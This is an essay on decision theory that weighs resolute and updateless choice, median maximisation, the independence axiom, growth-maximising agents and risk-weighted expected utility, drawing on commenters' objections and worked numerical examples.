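The usual argument for choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't involve medians. Suppose you are dying in a desert, and a driver who can predict your choices will take you to town only if you'll pay $100 when you arrive. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing. An agent that considers only what is still possible wouldn't pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, would pay, so the driver takes it to town and it survives.

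A sophisticated agent would want to make itself pay the driver. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay imagines that such an agent values its life at $1 million. It would give someone $999,999 now in return for a promise to give it $100.01 when it pays the driver, because the extra cent would be enough to make it pay. A resolute agent doesn't need such an expensive arrangement to make it pay.

An agent that is willing to pay the driver can still be an expected utility maximiser if it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Another commenter argued against Kendiukhov that an updateless agent obeys independence when it chooses among policies, although its individual actions may appear to violate it. The hitchhiker case is a reason to evaluate whole policies, but not to evaluate them by their medians.

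### Gustafsson's dilemma

Thornley also objected that Kendiukhov ignores Gustafsson's main argument against resolute choice. When a resolute agent carries out its plan, it either acts against its present preferences or has changed them. Acting against them seems irrational, because the agent could have something it likes better. Changing them may be sensible, but it doesn't show that the original preferences were rational.

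Suppose the median maximiser takes the $100 after the first draw. If it still ranks its remaining options by their medians, it prefers the gamble and is acting against its own preference. If it now prefers the $100, it no longer ranks those options by their medians. It may, for example, have adopted the pass mark, which satisfies independence.

One commenter put the first half of the dilemma more bluntly, arguing that money pumps are bad because they leave the agent with less than it could have had. Refusing the gamble when the agent wants it has the same result, by the agent's own present standards. It would be strange to give up independence to keep one's preferences and then have to act against them to avoid a loss.

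Machina can reply that the agent did not change its preferences. On this view, it always wanted to take the $100 after a draw with a 40% chance of nothing, and would want the gamble only if there had been no earlier risk.

This reply avoids the dilemma, but it works only if the agent may reasonably care about its past risks. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. It argues that an agent who has paid for something must not treat "having paid when I could have kept it for free" as a separate outcome with its own value.

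Kendiukhov gives a positive reason for caring about the other branch. Suppose you choose in advance between a sure $5,000 and an even chance of doubling or halving your wealth. You have a 10% chance of getting the option you chose, and otherwise you receive C. He suggests that if C is $1 million, it acts as a safety net, so you can take the risky option, but if C is nothing, the sure $5,000 becomes more attractive.

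A commenter replied that Kendiukhov's safety net is incomplete, because the risky option gives you a 5% chance of halving your wealth whatever C is, and you don't receive C when that happens. Another commenter pointed out that most people in Allais's problem choose the safer option when the shared part of the gambles is $1 million, and the riskier one when it is nothing. The safety-net argument would support the opposite choices, so it can't justify their preferences.

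### Are growth maximisers resolute?

Kendiukhov's main example of a good resolute chooser is an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. In ergodicity economics, such an agent uses logarithmic utility when results multiply and linear utility when they add. Kendiukhov argues that the agent violates independence, because its preference between two options depends on the process they belong to. He thinks a trader can't exploit the agent, because the agent chooses a strategy for the whole process and keeps to it.

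One commenter objected that expected utility maximisers also keep to their strategies. To show that growth maximisers are different, Kendiukhov would need a case where the agent keeps to its strategy even though it would choose differently if it reconsidered. Ordinary compounding bets don't provide one, because a logarithmic investor chooses the same stake whether it considers one bet or the whole sequence.

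Another commenter argued that an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would behave like a growth maximiser in general. Kendiukhov answered that they differ when results add, because the growth maximiser is then indifferent to risk and the logarithmic agent is still cautious. The commenter replied that the difference is tiny when bets are small. If an agent has wealth W and might win or lose x dollars, then

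ln(W + x) − ln W ≈ x/W

when x is small, so it treats the bet almost linearly. When bets are large, the linear agent's behaviour looks like a mistake even for someone who wants to maximise growth. With $1,000, it would accept an even chance of winning $950 or losing $900. If it lost, it would have only $100 left and couldn't afford to take the bet again.

Kendiukhov maintains that the violation is real, because the process in one branch can change what the agent prefers in another. Suppose an agent with $1,000 will take part in some process C if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent can accept or refuse an even chance of gaining $500 or losing $400. Suppose also that the agent maximizes expected log wealth if C is compounding and expected dollars if C is additive. If C is compounding, the agent refuses the bet, because it values accepting at √(1,500 × 600) ≈ $949 in total wealth,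 which is less than the $1,000 it already has. If C is additive, it accepts, because it gains $50 on average.

This would be a genuine violation of independence. But if the coin lands heads, C can no longer happen. If the agent then re-evaluates the bet, it may want to abandon its plan, and Gustafsson's dilemma applies. Kendiukhov replies that the agent's preference was always about the whole trajectory, so it neither changes nor conflicts with what the agent does. This position is consistent but strange for a growth maximiser, because respecting a process that the agent never took part in will not make its wealth grow any faster.

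Other commenters questioned whether the agent has complete preferences. One argued that it can't compare a bet that adds with a bet that multiplies, since no single formula suits both. Kendiukhov said it should use a different formula for each. Another commenter asked what the agent should do if it doesn't know whether its future bets will add or multiply. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed utility for final wealth would average over the possibilities, but an agent that gets its utility function from the process doesn't yet have a utility function to average.

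### Independence among policies

Fallenstein argues that an agent should rank its policies by expected utility even if it chooses only once. A perfect reasoner could write down what to do in every situation in one lookup table, so it would make a single choice among possible tables. It would never trade back and forth, but Fallenstein thinks that avoiding this isn't enough.

She gives the example of a bet by post. You must write down heads or tails before someone tosses a fair coin. You win $10,000 if you correctly choose heads, $100 if you correctly choose tails, and $1 if you are wrong. There is a 3% chance that the organiser will have to cancel the game and send you a book instead. Your choice makes no difference if the game is cancelled, and you would rather have chosen heads if it goes ahead, so you should choose heads without needing to know how much you like the book.

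Fallenstein compares this to learning from evidence. If one result of an experiment would make you more confident in a claim, and the other would leave your confidence unchanged, you should already be more confident than you are. Likewise, if one piece of news would make a plan look better, and the other would not make it look worse, you should already think better of the plan.

The median maximiser wants the best median for the whole policy, so it would reject choosing a plan by comparing options within one branch, as Fallenstein's argument requires. In the two-stage example, it prefers the gamble if it gets to choose, and its plan makes no difference if it doesn't. The argument therefore implies that it should plan to gamble, but that plan has a median of zero. The argument supports independence without appealing to a trader, but it relies on the same event-wise dominance that Stefánsson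 rejects.

Fallenstein also argues that a consistent goal should depend on features of the world and not on which agent is pursuing it. She imagines two AI systems with identical preferences, one of which controls the world's nuclear weapons. If each system's preferences depend on whether it could have blown up the Earth, the two can come into conflict even though neither wants to blow it up.

Resolute median maximisers can disagree in a similar way. Suppose two of them must choose jointly between $100 and the gamble, and will share the proceeds. One has just escaped a 40% chance of getting nothing, and the other began with this choice. The first wants the $100 and the second wants the gamble, even though they use the same rule and face the same future. Machina would say they may reasonably want different things because they have different pasts. Fallenstein would say they aren't trying to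 achieve the same thing, although they seem to be.

Kendiukhov accepts that independence is almost trivially true for Fallenstein's perfect reasoner, but says that real agents live in time and can't survey all possible histories from outside. This objection is awkward for him because, as one commenter noticed, a resolute chooser also surveys the possible histories in advance and commits to a plan for all of them. If that is a good way to choose, he can't dismiss Fallenstein's argument on the grounds that it starts with such a survey.

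For most expected utility maximisers, choosing once and choosing at every step give the same result. A commenter on Fallenstein's essay mentioned an exception, the absent-minded driver. He passes two identical junctions and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p each time, the plan is worth

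4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3.

Under this plan, a junction he reaches has a 60% chance of being the first. If he treats that chance as fixed and recalculates, he prefers a p of 1/3, so he wants to depart from the best plan even though he uses expected values throughout. Another commenter denied that he should use the 60% in this way.

### Paying in two possible situations

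Mennen, a commenter in an online debate about the median rule, gave an example in which an agent can lose while making only one decision. The agent chooses between A and B in either situation X or situation Y, but in Y it has only a 50% chance of receiving what it chose and otherwise gets C. Suppose it prefers A in X and B in Y, which violates independence, and that it pays a small fee for its choice in each.

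If Y is twice as likely as X, the agent has a one-in-three chance of ending up with each of A, B and C. It could have had the same chances for free by choosing B in X and A in Y. But no trader can lead it through both decisions, because it will face only one of them.

We can give the median maximiser a similar problem by making A the gamble and B the $100. In situation X, it can have the $100 for free or pay $1 for the gamble. In situation Y, it has a 40% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise gets the gamble for free or the $100 for a $1 fee, which it must pay before the draw. If X has a probability of 3/8 and Y has a probability of 5/8, its policies give these medians at the start:

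| Choice in X | Choice in Y | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, for $1 | $100, for $1 | $99 |
| $100, free | Gamble, free | **$100** |
| $100, free | $100, for $1 | $99 |
| Gamble, for $1 | Gamble, free | $0 |

An agent that chooses its policy before it knows which situation it will face pays nothing, so it avoids the loss, just as it avoids an ordinary money pump. But an agent that first considers its choices after learning its situation pays in either case. In X it pays for the gamble, because $999 is better than $100, and in Y it pays for the $100, because $99 is better than nothing.

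Someone who disagreed with Mennen argued that an agent with only one decision can't be inconsistent. Mennen replied that it can be inconsistent between possible worlds. That reply is a fair criticism of an agent that claims to choose complete policies, since a complete policy covers both worlds. It is weaker against an agent that cares only about the situation it is actually in. In X, that agent paid a dollar for something it preferred, and it may not care that it would also have paid in Y.

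### When the sequence begins

Whether an agent avoids the problem in Mennen's example depends on when it chooses its policy. A median maximiser that planned before the 40% risk takes the $100, but one that planned afterwards takes the gamble, and maximising the median doesn't determine when to plan. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay dislikes resolute choice because it relies on a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy. A life has no obvious time of that kind, unlike a textbook problem, which begins with its first move.

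An updateless agent could choose its policy using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. But a person has never been able to choose a policy without any evidence, and their preferences come partly from experience. There may be no answer to what they would have chosen before they had any experience.

The number of policies is another obstacle. Suppose an agent makes five yes-or-no decisions and sees a coin toss between consecutive decisions. It has 31 possible decision points, counting each sequence of tosses separately, and 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) policies. An expected utility maximiser can work backwards from the last decision, comparing two options at each point. A median maximiser can't work backwards using medians alone, and needs something like Li and colleagues' more complicated calculation.

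No real agent can list all its future decisions. Fallenstein concedes that people can't write such a giant lookup table and have to follow general principles instead. If something unforeseen happens, the agent has to extend its policy and decide whether to count from now or from the original starting point.

Suppose the agent with 20,000 dangerous days has used all 6,931 of its unprotected ones when a new medicine gives it 10,000 extra days of life. If it counts from now, it can go unprotected for another 6,931 days. If it asks what it would have planned at the start, had it known about the medicine, it should keep taking precautions. The second method protects it better, and here it only needs to remember how many risks it has taken. In general, it would have to remember the odds and payoffs of every branch that might have happened.

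### Risk-weighted utility over a life

Kendiukhov argues that the independence axiom is too strong, citing as evidence several theories that relax it, including rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman's later version of prospect theory. Thornley replied that, as he recalled, these two were proposed to describe how people choose, not how they should. He added that Lara Buchak does defend rank-dependent utility as an account of rational choice, under the name risk-weighted expected utility.

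The theory starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting it. If the possible utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and pₖ is the chance of getting at least uₖ, the value of a gamble is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. With r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements it might not get. Buchak's defenders compare this to caring about equality. A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay describes Buchak's analogy between a person's possible future selves and the members of a population, whose welfare we needn't simply add up.

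Suppose an agent uses r(p) = p² and gives each dollar the same utility. It values one of Samuelson's bets, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, at

−100 + (½)² × 300 = −$25,

so it refuses. Its opinion changes when it applies the same formula to the total of several bets:

| Number of bets | Average total | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
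| 3 | $150 | about $9 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,150 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | about $491,500 |

The package's average payoff grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the deduction for risk grows roughly with the square root of that number. With 10,000 bets, the agent values the package at about 98% of its average payoff, even though it would refuse every bet if it judged each one separately.

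The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this creates a dilemma for theories like Buchak's. If the agent applies the theory to its whole life, it makes almost the same choices as an expected utility maximiser, so the theory no longer supports much of the caution it was meant to justify. If the agent applies it to single choices, it can keep its caution, but it needs a reason to ignore all its other decisions. The agent in the table would give up a package it values at about $4,150 as a whole because it dislikes each part.

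Applying the theory to a whole life would still make a difference when one decision is much more important than the rest. A person of ordinary means who is offered a sure $1 million can't expect a lifetime of similar offers to even out the risk of refusing it. Buchak's theory could allow them to take the money even if it required them to accept nearly all of Samuelson's bets. But the right choice would depend on the other decisions they expect to face, so they can't apply the theory to their life without at least a rough list of those decisions.
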